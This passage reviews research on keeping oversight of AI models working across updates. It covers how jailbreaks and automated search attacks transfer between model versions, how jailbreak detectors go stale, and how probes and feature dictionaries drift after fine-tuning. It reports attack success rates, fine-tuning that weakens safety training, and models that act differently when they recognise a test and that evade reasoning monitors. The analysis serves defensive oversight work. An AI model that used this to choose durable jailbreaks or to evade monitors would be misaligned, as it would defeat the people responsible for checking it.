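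An attacker targeting several versions of a model can save an input that worked once and send it again. They can also keep a search procedure, usually a program that writes a message, reads the model's reply and rewrites the message until something works. After an update, the saved input may fail while the procedure can still find one that works.

### Why attacks carry over

An attack transfers if an input built for one model also works on another. According to earlier research reviewed in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024), transfer depends heavily on whether the two models react similarly to small changes in the input.

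Image classifiers show why. Write g_A for the gradient of model A, the list of numbers that says how fast A's score for the wrong answer rises as each pixel changes. A small change δ to the image raises that score by about g_A · δ, so for a change of a given size, the attacker does best by following the direction of g_A. The same change raises model B's score by about

|g_B| × |δ| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, cos θ is 1, and the attack works as well on B as one made for B. At 60 degrees it has half that effect, and at 90 degrees it has none.

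Models trained on the same data tend to react alike, as do a model and its fine-tuned copies. The formula fits language models only loosely, because words can't change by a tiny amount, but ancestry still matters for them. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks built by a search on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model, and Vicuna, a close relative. The jailbreaks worked 40.2% of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, but only 0.6% to 21.8% of the time on descendants of seven other models. The lowest rate was for descendants of Llama 2 13B, so attacks don't always transfer between models that share a family name.

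Jailbreaks transfer unevenly to models from other makers. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built jailbreaks on Vicuna for 160 questions that break AI companies' usage policies, then tried them on seven other models. Jailbreaks from one search method worked for 98% of the questions on Vicuna and an average of 51% on the others. The success rate for another method fell from 87% to 34%, which was worse than asking the questions plainly (39%).

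### Saved jailbreaks and fresh searches

Chu and colleagues also repeated their attacks on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched GPT-3.5 to a newer version, and nearly every attack on it became weaker. Jailbreaks written by hand largely stopped working, as did most of those that hid the request by encoding or translating it. Three search procedures remained fairly effective. Results for GPT-4, which stayed on the same version throughout, changed much less.

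This suggests that jailbreaks stop working more because of new versions than because time passes, though a single version change in one model is weak evidence. The hand-written jailbreaks were also unusually easy for OpenAI to find, because Chu and colleagues had chosen the ones with the most votes on a public website.

The same split appears in their results for three successive Llama models. The search procedures in the table use only a model's replies, not its weights.

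| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written jailbreaks (average of three) | 16% | 1% | 0% |
| Search: GPTFuzz | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| Search: PAIR | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| Search: TAP | 44% | 47% | 43% |
| Search: LAA | 88% | 88% | 55% |
| No attack, question asked plainly | 31% | 39% | 39% |

On Llama 3, the hand-written jailbreaks did much worse than no jailbreak, because they led the model to refuse questions it would otherwise have answered. Chu and colleagues suspect that Llama models detect the unusual features of jailbreaks as well as harmful questions, which would mean that reusing an old jailbreak makes an attack easier to detect.

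The searches lasted longer, but on the two newer models PAIR and TAP succeeded only 2 to 8 percentage points more often than asking directly. Direct requests have such a high success rate because the questions include milder topics, such as political campaigning, on which most models comply anyway.

Newer versions aren't always harder to attack. Liu and colleagues tested successive GPT, Llama and Qwen models, and later extended the study to newer releases. They measured how well the models resisted search-based jailbreaks and inputs that cause misclassification, and how well they told true answers from false ones. The second of three GPT-3.5 versions resisted jailbreaks better than the first, but did worst of the three on the other two tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were somewhat more robust overall. Larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones.

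Liu and colleagues found that the Llama 3 models did much worse than their predecessors on all three kinds of test, but the average success rate of Chu and colleagues' jailbreaks fell from 36% on Llama 2 to 29% on Llama 3. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues also tested versions without chat training, which usually includes the safety training. An overseer who hears that "Llama 3 is more robust" would need to know which version was tested and what it was tested against.

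### Three Anthropic models in 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is a much larger and more recent comparison. It reports attacks on three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The test set contained 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy to cybersecurity.

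Franco tried several kinds of attack. Fixed templates disguised each request in one of six standard ways, such as a code or a role-play. In one-shot persuasion, an uncensored AI model made one attempt, rewriting the request to sound legitimate. In tree search, the attacking model tried several rewrites and refined the most promising ones based on the replies. A scoring model flagged apparent successes, which were then reviewed by five judge models, each from a different company. An attack counted as a success only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful.

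| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The fixed templates almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Two years earlier, Chu and colleagues got an encoding trick to work on 49% of their questions to GPT-4. The models, questions and judges were different, so the two figures don't show how fast such attacks stop working, but templates of this kind have clearly lost most of their value.

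The bottom row is the fairest comparison, because all three models faced the same requests under both of those attacks. By this measure Fable 5 was about twice as hard to break as Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 was easier to break than either. An overseer who had given up on persuasion after testing Fable 5 would have been wrong about the next version. (Franco also ran PAIR on the first two models, with success rates of 7.66% and 4.70%, but neither run covered all the requests.)

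Part of the difference comes from how often each model replied. Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that often returns nothing looks robust. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates on all three models (10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%), but persuasion's success rates still differed (3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%).

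The models also failed on different subjects. Requests about phishing and ransomware succeeded 26.7% of the time on Opus 4.8 and almost never on the two Fable models. Requests about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any subject. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. The same methods exposed weaknesses in every version, but a list of one version's weak subjects would have poorly predicted those of the next.

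The ranking depends partly on how many of the five judges had to agree. Fable 5 came out best whatever the number, but if one or two votes had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have come out slightly worse than Fable 5.1.

A bigger problem is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, using a newer attacking model that may have been better. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rates of tree search and persuasion by a similar factor. But among attempts that got a reply, the rate for tree search rose by about a quarter between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, while the rate for persuasion rose almost fourteenfold.

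This argument isn't conclusive. Persuasion gives the attacker only one try, so success depends on how well it writes, whereas a search can recover from a weak start. Franco also argues that a better attacker can't explain why tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. But the scoring model for tree search had changed too. The judges upheld 94% of what the new scorer flagged on Fable 5.1, compared with 60% of what the old one flagged on Fable 5. A stricter scorer could have rejected some real successes before the judges saw them.

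A new attacker probably doesn't explain the whole fourteenfold rise, but it could explain a good part of it. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size, and notes that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question.

### Weaknesses that fine-tuned models inherit

Many companies build their products by fine-tuning a public model. An attacker can download the same public model and practise attacks on it without contacting the product. Tan and colleagues tested this with eight public models, fine-tuning each for five tasks, including mathematics and coding.

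One of their comparisons comes close to separating saved inputs from search procedures. Using 100 harmful requests, they ran a search called GCG directly on the fine-tuned models. They also ran it on the original public models and tried the resulting jailbreaks on the fine-tuned ones. The table shows results for four of the eight models, and its last column covers a method that Tan and colleagues designed to find jailbreaks that carry over.

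| Public model | GCG, run on the fine-tuned model | GCG, carried over from the public model | Tan and colleagues' method, carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% |

Across all eight models, the carried-over GCG jailbreaks succeeded 32% to 56% as often as a fresh search. Some of the shortfall may come from searches that had already failed on the public model, because a jailbreak counted as carried over only if it worked on both models.

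The last column shows that a saved input can be far more durable if it is designed to be. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of the public model for other tasks, trained a small classifier to recognise which jailbreaks survived, and then favoured jailbreaks of that kind in their search. An overseer could choose an emergency message in the same way, by testing candidates on copies of the agent given different kinds of further training.

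Quantization changed the success rate of these durable jailbreaks by no more than six percentage points in either direction. Further training on human preferences lowered it by 5 to 13 points, leaving it at 54% or more for every model. All eight models were small, with 7 to 13 billion weights.

Fine-tuning can also create vulnerabilities by weakening a model's safety training. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on several question-and-answer datasets, then tested each resulting model with three search-based attacks.

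| Fine-tuning data | Average success of the attacks |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 18.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
| General harmless instructions | 20.4% |
| Law | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| Harmful answers, first set | 42.5% |
| Harmful answers, second set | 61.7% |

Pandey and colleagues take this as evidence that harmless data can make a model more vulnerable by accident. The evidence is weak for any single dataset. Their success rates differ by multiples of 1.25 percentage points, which suggests 80 test requests per attack. If so, the largest rise after harmless fine-tuning, 5 points for one of the searches, means that four more requests succeeded. But the effect of the harmful data is much too large to be due to chance.

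Together with Tan and colleagues' results, this suggests that after ordinary fine-tuning of an agent, an overseer's search methods should work about as well as before, and some saved inputs should still work. But if the new training data contains harmful answers, earlier results about what the agent refuses could be badly wrong after a single update.

### Replacing a model after a leak

If someone steals a model's weights, its owner can replace the model, but a new one trained on the same data will probably share many of the old one's weaknesses. Ding and colleagues looked for a way to train replacements without those shared weaknesses. They trained each version of an image classifier with some extra artificial images unrelated to the task, aiming to make each version learn different irrelevant features and therefore have different weaknesses.

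Researchers trained 50 versions of a model for each of three tasks and picked a sequence of eight. The replacements were about as accurate as the original. Attacks built on one version succeeded on another an average of 19% of the time for classifiers of everyday objects, 13% for skin cancers and 2% for faces.

Attackers did far better when they had the weights of every earlier version, and their success rate reached 75.2% by the eighth version of the object classifier. An attack that works on all seven earlier versions probably exploits a weakness they share, which the eighth is likely to have too. A filter that recognises attacks built on earlier versions cut the rate to 22.5%.

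Nobody has shown that the same holds for language models. If it does, an overseer should keep old versions of the agent even after retiring them. A weakness found in only one old version may soon disappear, but weaknesses that recur across versions are the best ones to look for in the next.

Tan and colleagues propose a defence for language models that is more like the use of secret seeds in software diversity. Before fine-tuning a public model, the developer secretly reorders and rescales its weights without changing its answers. In models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B, this cut the success rate of the team's own carried-over jailbreaks from 69.6% to 18.2%. Because the rearrangement alone doesn't change the model's answers, the protection must come from how it alters the fine-tuning that follows. An attacker who obtained the rearranged weights might be able to work out the secret.

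### Detectors that fall behind

A jailbreak detector is a separate program designed to recognise jailbreaks before or after they reach the model. It can go out of date even if the model never changes, because attackers invent new jailbreaks.

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how well a jailbreak detector works over time, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month and set it to give false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% in the last month.

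The real rate of decline is less certain than these figures suggest. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated samples of 76 originals from a public website. Piet and colleagues used the website's votes to estimate which ones people would have used each day. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

Retraining solved the problem on this data. Each week, the detector labelled the new requests itself, and Piet and colleagues retrained it on those labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, as many as when it was retrained on human labels. The jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each week's detector could label the next week's correctly.

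The method needs a good start and frequent updates. Its results were worse when it started with only one week of human labels and had false alarms on 0.3% of harmless requests.

| How often the detector retrained on its own labels | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 97.3% |
| Monthly | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 95.5% |
| Never | 95.5% |

Retraining every two months was therefore no better than leaving the detector alone. With human labels, even that schedule caught 99.6%.

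The detector missed most attacks of a new kind, however often it retrained. Piet and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks from two automatic search methods, neither of which was represented in the data. Among the jailbreaks that got a harmful reply, it caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other. Because the detector learns from its own labels, it can't learn to catch attacks that it labels harmless.

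Piet and colleagues' second detector tests what a jailbreak does instead of how it reads. When a request gets a harmful reply, a program replaces the harmful question with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. This caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two searches, with no decline over the ten months. But it gave false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, ten times as many as the first detector, and it can start only after the model gives a harmful reply. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new kinds of attack for people to examine.

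### Test results that change between releases

Overseers also rely on tests of how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its report on the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, eleven weeks later.

Most results on OpenAI's alignment tests stayed about the same, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In simulated office work, the new model took improper actions less often. But in two tests it was more likely to omit that something, such as a file it couldn't find, had blocked its work. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much rarer.

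A team that knew only that the overall results were similar could easily miss this. It might keep counting on the agent to report missing files, even though the agent now did so less reliably. A result from Codex also may not hold in another product that uses the same model.

The tests themselves can become less informative as models change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an unchanged score could hide worse behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI had already warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

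Developers also change which tests they report. The table of contents of the GPT-6 Astra report lists separate tests for fixed jailbreaks and for attacks spread over several messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models, lists only the tests for attacks spread over several messages. This leaves an overseer with no new fixed-jailbreak figure to compare with the old one, though dropping that test would make sense if fixed jailbreaks rarely work any more.

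The team should therefore try its saved message on every new version, which takes seconds, and keep a search procedure ready in case the message fails. In Chu and colleagues' tests, TAP took an average of 772 minutes for all 160 questions, or about five minutes each. That is fast enough to replace one message between updates, even on Composer's five-hour cycle. But a full survey of what the agent will refuse would take almost 13 hours at that speed, and the agent would change twice before it finished unless the team ran the survey on several machines at once.

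## Whether readings of a model's internals survive its updates

The team can see straight away when its saved message stops working, because the agent carries on with its task. The probe for harmful intent can fail without any such sign. After an update it still scores every prompt, and the scores may look much as they did before, even if they no longer have much to do with harm.

### How a linear probe works

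To fit a probe, the team labels a few hundred prompts as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually several thousand numbers per prompt. They rescale each number so that none dominates because its values are large. They then use logistic regression to find w and b for the probe's score, s(x) = w · a(x) + b. This method converts each score into a probability of harm, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

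Each prompt's activations are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the probe is a flat boundary across that space. The activations can move any distance at right angles to w without changing the probe's score, because the score depends only on their position along w.

AUC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one harmful and one harmless prompt, in which the harmful prompt scores higher. If three harmful prompts score 4, 2 and 1, and three harmless ones score 3, 0 and −1, the harmful prompt scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

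### How activations move under a fixed boundary

As a simplified example, suppose a model has only two activations. Harmful prompts cluster around (1, 0) and harmless ones around (−1, 0), and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The old probe's score is the first activation, and its boundary is at zero. An update then moves both clusters.

| What the update does | Harmful centre | Harmless centre | AUC, old probe | AUC, new probe |
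|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rotates by 30° | (0.87, 0.5) | (−0.87, −0.5) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Rotates by 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Rotates by 90° | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Adds 3 to the first number | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The clusters stay equally far apart in every row, so a newly fitted probe always works as well as the old one originally did. After a 90° rotation, the old probe does no better than chance, although the model still separates harmful from harmless prompts just as clearly. After the shift in the last row, the old probe still ranks prompts well but flags about 98% of the harmless ones. Shire and Kim's tests showed a less extreme version of this problem.

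For round clusters of equal size, the old probe's AUC after a rotation by the angle θ is

AUC = Φ(d × cos θ / √2)

where d is the distance between the centres in standard deviations (2 in this example) and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The cosine falls slowly at first, so a rotation of 30° leaves 87% of the separation and costs only 0.03 of AUC.

### Which probes went stale

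Duan fitted probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private personal data, and what Duan calls refusal-compliance, which separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that only sound unsafe. Each model had five probes for each property at each of six layers. With twelve types of update, that makes 2,880 combinations, of which Duan could run 2,520 because some quantized versions of Gemma were not publicly available.

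| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
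| QLoRA (LoRA on a quantized model) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast holds for any limit between 0.03 and 0.07, not just 0.05. Across that range, quantization caused large drops in less than 7% of tests, while every kind of LoRA caused them in more than 35%. Duan's explanation is that developers design quantization to preserve what the model computes, but don't design fine-tuning to do so.

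The four properties differed almost as much as the updates did. The last column of the next table shows how far an update would have to rotate the activations to lower each probe's AUC by 0.05. Those figures are calculated from the formula for round clusters and are not from Duan.

| Property | Median AUC before the update | Large drops, all updates | Rotation needed for a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|
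| Private data | 0.85 | 57% | 36° |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 38° |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 45° |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.99 | 8% | 50° |

The order is the same in both columns. A probe that separates its two classes widely has more room to lose separation, so the properties may differ partly because some probes were better to begin with. With only four properties, the matching order could be a coincidence. Duan also points out that two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the models to remove private data from text, which probably changed what the private-data probe was reading.

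A small fall in AUC can come with a larger loss in practice. After an update, the median harmfulness probe's AUC fell by only 0.024, but with false alarms held at 1%, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell by 10 percentage points.

### Probes that survived bigger changes

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, which had learned to predict text but had no chat training. Each had two successors, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger model R1.

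Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, "kill" appears in a safe prompt about killing a Python process and an unsafe one about killing a person. He always tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training. For each model, he also measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

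That direction rotated by 30° to 35° in the reasoning models and by 17° to 34° in the chat models. Yet the AUC of the old probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating long prompts from short ones, rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

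The round-cluster formula predicts fairly small losses at these angles, and the actual losses were even smaller. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, compared with the 82% to 86% the formula predicts. Some of the rotation may have been at right angles to w, where it can't affect the score. Tsatsos treats this as tentative because the chat models showed no such pattern.

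The old probes were still slightly out of date. Newly fitted probes beat them on all eight successors, by 0.006 to 0.033. Safe and unsafe prompts were easier to tell apart in the successors than in the base models, which made up for part of the old probes' loss.

### Why the results differ

The choice of property explains much of the gap. Duan's refusal-compliance probes also used XSTest, and their median AUC fell by only 0.005, well within Tsatsos's range. Nearly half of Duan's large drops (360 of 768) came from private-data probes, which Tsatsos didn't test.

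But XSTest probes can also go out of date. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's setup with two Qwen2.5 models. After they fine-tuned each model on 256 or 512 examples of refusing harmful requests, the AUC of ordinary probes fell by between 0.048 and 0.098. That is a larger drop than Tsatsos's study found after training on 800,000 examples, so the amount of training can't be what matters most.

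The aim of the training may matter more. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model on equal amounts of different data, safety training changed the false-alarm rate more than general training did. Teaching a model to refuse changes how it handles the prompts that a harmfulness probe is meant to detect. However, Duan's refusal-compliance probes held up fairly well after safety training. Part of that disagreement may come from averaging, because Bakker and Louizos report means over six layers, and one bad layer affects a mean more than it affects Duan's median.

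The position the probe reads from could also matter. Duan used the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model begins its answer, where training on answers seems likely to have the most effect. Tsatsos used raw text and averaged over the last eight tokens. In twelve comparisons, Duan found that probes reading the model's response lost 0.082 of AUC, while those reading the prompt lost 0.030.

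The choice of layer seems less important. Tsatsos picked the layers that best separated the two classes, whereas Duan used the same six layers throughout, regardless of how well they separated them. But when Tsatsos tried a simpler probe at every layer of every network, the largest loss was only 0.030.

The studies also summarise their results differently. Duan counts large drops, while Tsatsos averages over eight groups of prompts, which can hide a large drop in one group. When Tsatsos kept the layer fixed, the Llama 3.1 probe's score fell by an average of 0.019 in the reasoning model, but by 0.125 on prompts about historical events.

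Neither summary shows whether the alarm threshold still works. Shire and Kim built a check from Duan's AUC criteria and applied it to cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. It detected 1.9% of them, while a check that estimated the false-alarm rate from stored harmless prompts detected 91.8%. The probes in Tsatsos's study had a similar problem. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

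An agent that its developers keep fine-tuning for particular purposes is more like Duan's case than Tsatsos's. The team should therefore expect some of its probes to fail, especially those for narrow properties such as private data, even if its harmfulness probe keeps its AUC.

### Realigning the activations

Labelling prompts again after each update takes work, but a stale probe often doesn't need it. The team can run the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the new one, which gives it pairs of activations, a(x) and a′(x). It then looks for a matrix A such that

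A a′(x) ≈ a(x)

and gives the old probe A a′(x) instead of a′(x). In the two-dimensional example, if the update rotated everything by 30°, A would rotate it back.

Duan tested realignment in 216 further cases. In 105 of them the probe wasn't stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted if it regained half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the typical result was much better than it required. The private-data probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that the prompts no longer matched, the method failed badly, as expected.

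It has also worked on much staler probes. In three training runs in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs fully restored them. The same method also worked in all six attempts to transfer a probe between models trained from different random weights.

Rotation alone recovered about half of what Dingeto's probes had lost. Recovering the rest required a map that also stretched or skewed the activations in 16 to 64 directions, so real updates do more than rotate the activations. The figure of 1,500 steps shouldn't be applied to a large agent, because the models had at most 160 million weights and how far a step moves a model depends on the training settings.

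Realigning a probe does not correct its threshold, so the threshold has to be reset as well. Shire and Kim fitted maps of this kind for nine cases in each of three groups of updates. With one common type of map, the false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, even though the AUC was fine.

Realignment also cannot recover information that a linear probe can no longer find in the new model. Dingeto trained one model with an extra objective that kept certain words readable from its activations, then continued training without that objective. New probes fitted at each stage identified the right word 99% of the time before the objective was removed, 32% after 250 steps without it, and 17% after 2,000 steps, which is close to the rate for a model never trained with the objective.

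More ordinary training can cause both problems at once. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models prompts that assign tasks to several names, and fitted probes to read which task belonged to which name. As one model went through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A refitted probe reached 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The other half was a real change in what a linear probe could read.

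Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, models trained by reinforcement learning alone had activations almost identical to those of their base models, and the AUC changed by at most 0.002. Cursor also trains Composer with reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from these results which of the two cases it resembles.

When developers train a model to lower a probe's score, the frozen probe soon stops working, but a newly fitted probe can still detect the property, according to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026).

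### Probes built to carry over

The team could build a probe that depends less on the exact activations, instead of repairing one after each update. Bakker and Louizos do this with a fixed set of several hundred example prompts, called anchors. They measure the angles between a new prompt's activations and those of the anchors, and fit the probe to those angles. If an update rotates all the activations together, the angles stay the same. Each prompt has one angle per anchor, even in models with layers of different sizes, so one probe can run on both.

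The main version of the method joins the activations of several layers, or of the whole network, before measuring the angles. It lost much less performance than ordinary probes after the refusal training.

| Model | AUC lost, ordinary probes | AUC lost, anchored probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.033 to 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048 to 0.081 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

Much of the benefit may come from combining layers. Anchored probes that used one layer at a time did worse than ordinary probes on the 7B model after all four updates. The tables for these updates include no ordinary probe that combined layers, so the effect of anchoring is hard to separate from the effect of combining layers. The main version also did best when the anchors' activations came from the old model. This is a little surprising, because rotating the new model's activations would change their angles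 to the old anchors. It suggests that these updates did something other than rotate all the activations together.

Anchored probes can even work on models from other makers. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary safety probes between a Llama model and a Mistral model with layers of the same size, the probes did no better than chance. Across six models, anchored probes for unsafe replies that were moved to another model reached an average AUC of 0.86 on one dataset and 0.84 on another, compared with 0.95 and 0.87 on the models they were trained on.

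Some probes stopped working when they were moved to a different model. One that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing. A probe fitted on GPT-OSS-20B's own activations scored 0.79, so those activations did contain the information.

Comparing the geometry of two models has so far been a poor guide to whether a probe will work when moved from one to the other. In Tsatsos's study, the angle of rotation didn't predict the loss of AUC. Bakker and Louizos tried several measures of how similarly two models arrange the anchors, and none was reliable. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found that closer alignment between two models did not mean better transfer, and that very simple probes with no settings to tune carried over at least as well as tuned logistic regression. A team therefore still needs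 some labelled prompts to test whether an old probe works on a new model.

### Dictionaries of features

A probe looks for one property that somebody chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder tries to list everything a layer represents, as a dictionary of thousands of features. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the standard form. For activations a, the autoencoder computes

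f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes â as close to a as possible while keeping most of the features in f at zero. People then look at the text that makes each feature fire and give it a label, such as "deleting files".

Tsatsos describes two tests of whether a dictionary made for a base model works on the chat model built from it. Kissane and colleagues replaced the activations of a chat version of Mistral-7B with a dictionary's reconstruction of them. The model kept 98.85% of its ability to predict text with the base model's dictionary and 99.01% with a dictionary made for the chat model. For the first 2-billion-weight Gemma model, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

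Galichin and colleagues found that, in three model families, dictionaries trained on base models reconstructed the activations of chat models 7% to 8% less well. The features were still relevant in the chat models but fired in different patterns, a change they call feature drift.

Drift could be worse for an overseer than poor reconstruction because it is harder to notice. Suppose the feature labelled "deleting files" also starts to fire when the agent moves files. The dictionary may reconstruct the activations as accurately as before, but the label is now wrong, and an overseer who counts how often the feature fires will overestimate how many files the agent deletes.

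Quantization may also harm dictionaries more than it harms probes. Duan cites his own earlier work, in which compressing a model damaged dictionary features even though the model predicted text about as well as before.

### Comparing two versions directly

A fixed dictionary can also measure what an update changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the original dictionary of a small Gemma model to copies fine-tuned on four different tasks. Because the dictionary stays the same, any change in its features must come from the model. *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines the drift of feature i as the average size of its change over a set of texts,

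drift = average of |fᵢ(new model) − fᵢ(old model)|

A team could calculate this for every feature after an update and recheck the labels of the features that moved most. The calculation requires some text and both versions of the model, but no labelled prompts.

But a dictionary made for the old model has no features for concepts the update added. A new concept would show up as a worse reconstruction or as odd activity in old features. Crosscoders avoid this problem by learning a single dictionary for both versions. As Tsatsos explains, Minder and colleagues used them to find which features a base model and its chat version share and which are new in the chat version. However, someone has to train a new dictionary for each pair of versions and label the new features.

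Knowledge of how a model does something may stay accurate longer than any particular reading of its activations. Tsatsos cites research by Prakash and colleagues, who worked out how a model keeps track of which object has which property. After fine-tuning, the same components did the same job, only more strongly. Refusal appears to be an exception, which is a problem for teams that watch for harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues found that how a model computes a refusal depends on the training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism.

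### Several updates in a row

Suppose the team has 100 probes, and each fine-tuning update makes 43.3% of them stale, the rate Duan found for LoRA. If the failures were independent, the share still working after three updates would be

0.567³ = 0.18

so about 18 probes would be left. But the same probes tend to fail each time, as in any mixture of fragile and durable items. If exactly the same ones failed after every update, 57 would be left after three updates, or after thirty.

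Duan's results are much closer to the second case. LoRA and merged LoRA shared 98% of their large drops, but this is weak evidence because they are the same update run in two ways. The overlap with QLoRA is more informative. About three quarters of the probes that failed after either QLoRA or LoRA failed after both.

| Overlap between the failures of any two updates | Probes left after three updates |
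|---|---|
| Only what chance would produce | 18 |
| Three quarters | 45 to 50 |
| Complete | 57 |

These figures may be too optimistic, because Duan applied each update separately to the original model, and small losses could add up over successive updates. The median probe lost 0.037 of AUC in a LoRA update, which doesn't count as a large drop, but two such losses added together would. Later updates might also cancel earlier ones, and nobody seems to have measured which happens more often.

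Each of the forty updates that Composer could go through in eight days is probably much smaller than the fine-tuning in Duan's tests. Each might do too little damage to notice, even if together they gradually stop a probe from working. A team that compared each version only with the one before could miss this, so it needs to compare the latest version with the one on which it fitted the probe.

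## Programs and AI systems that rewrite themselves

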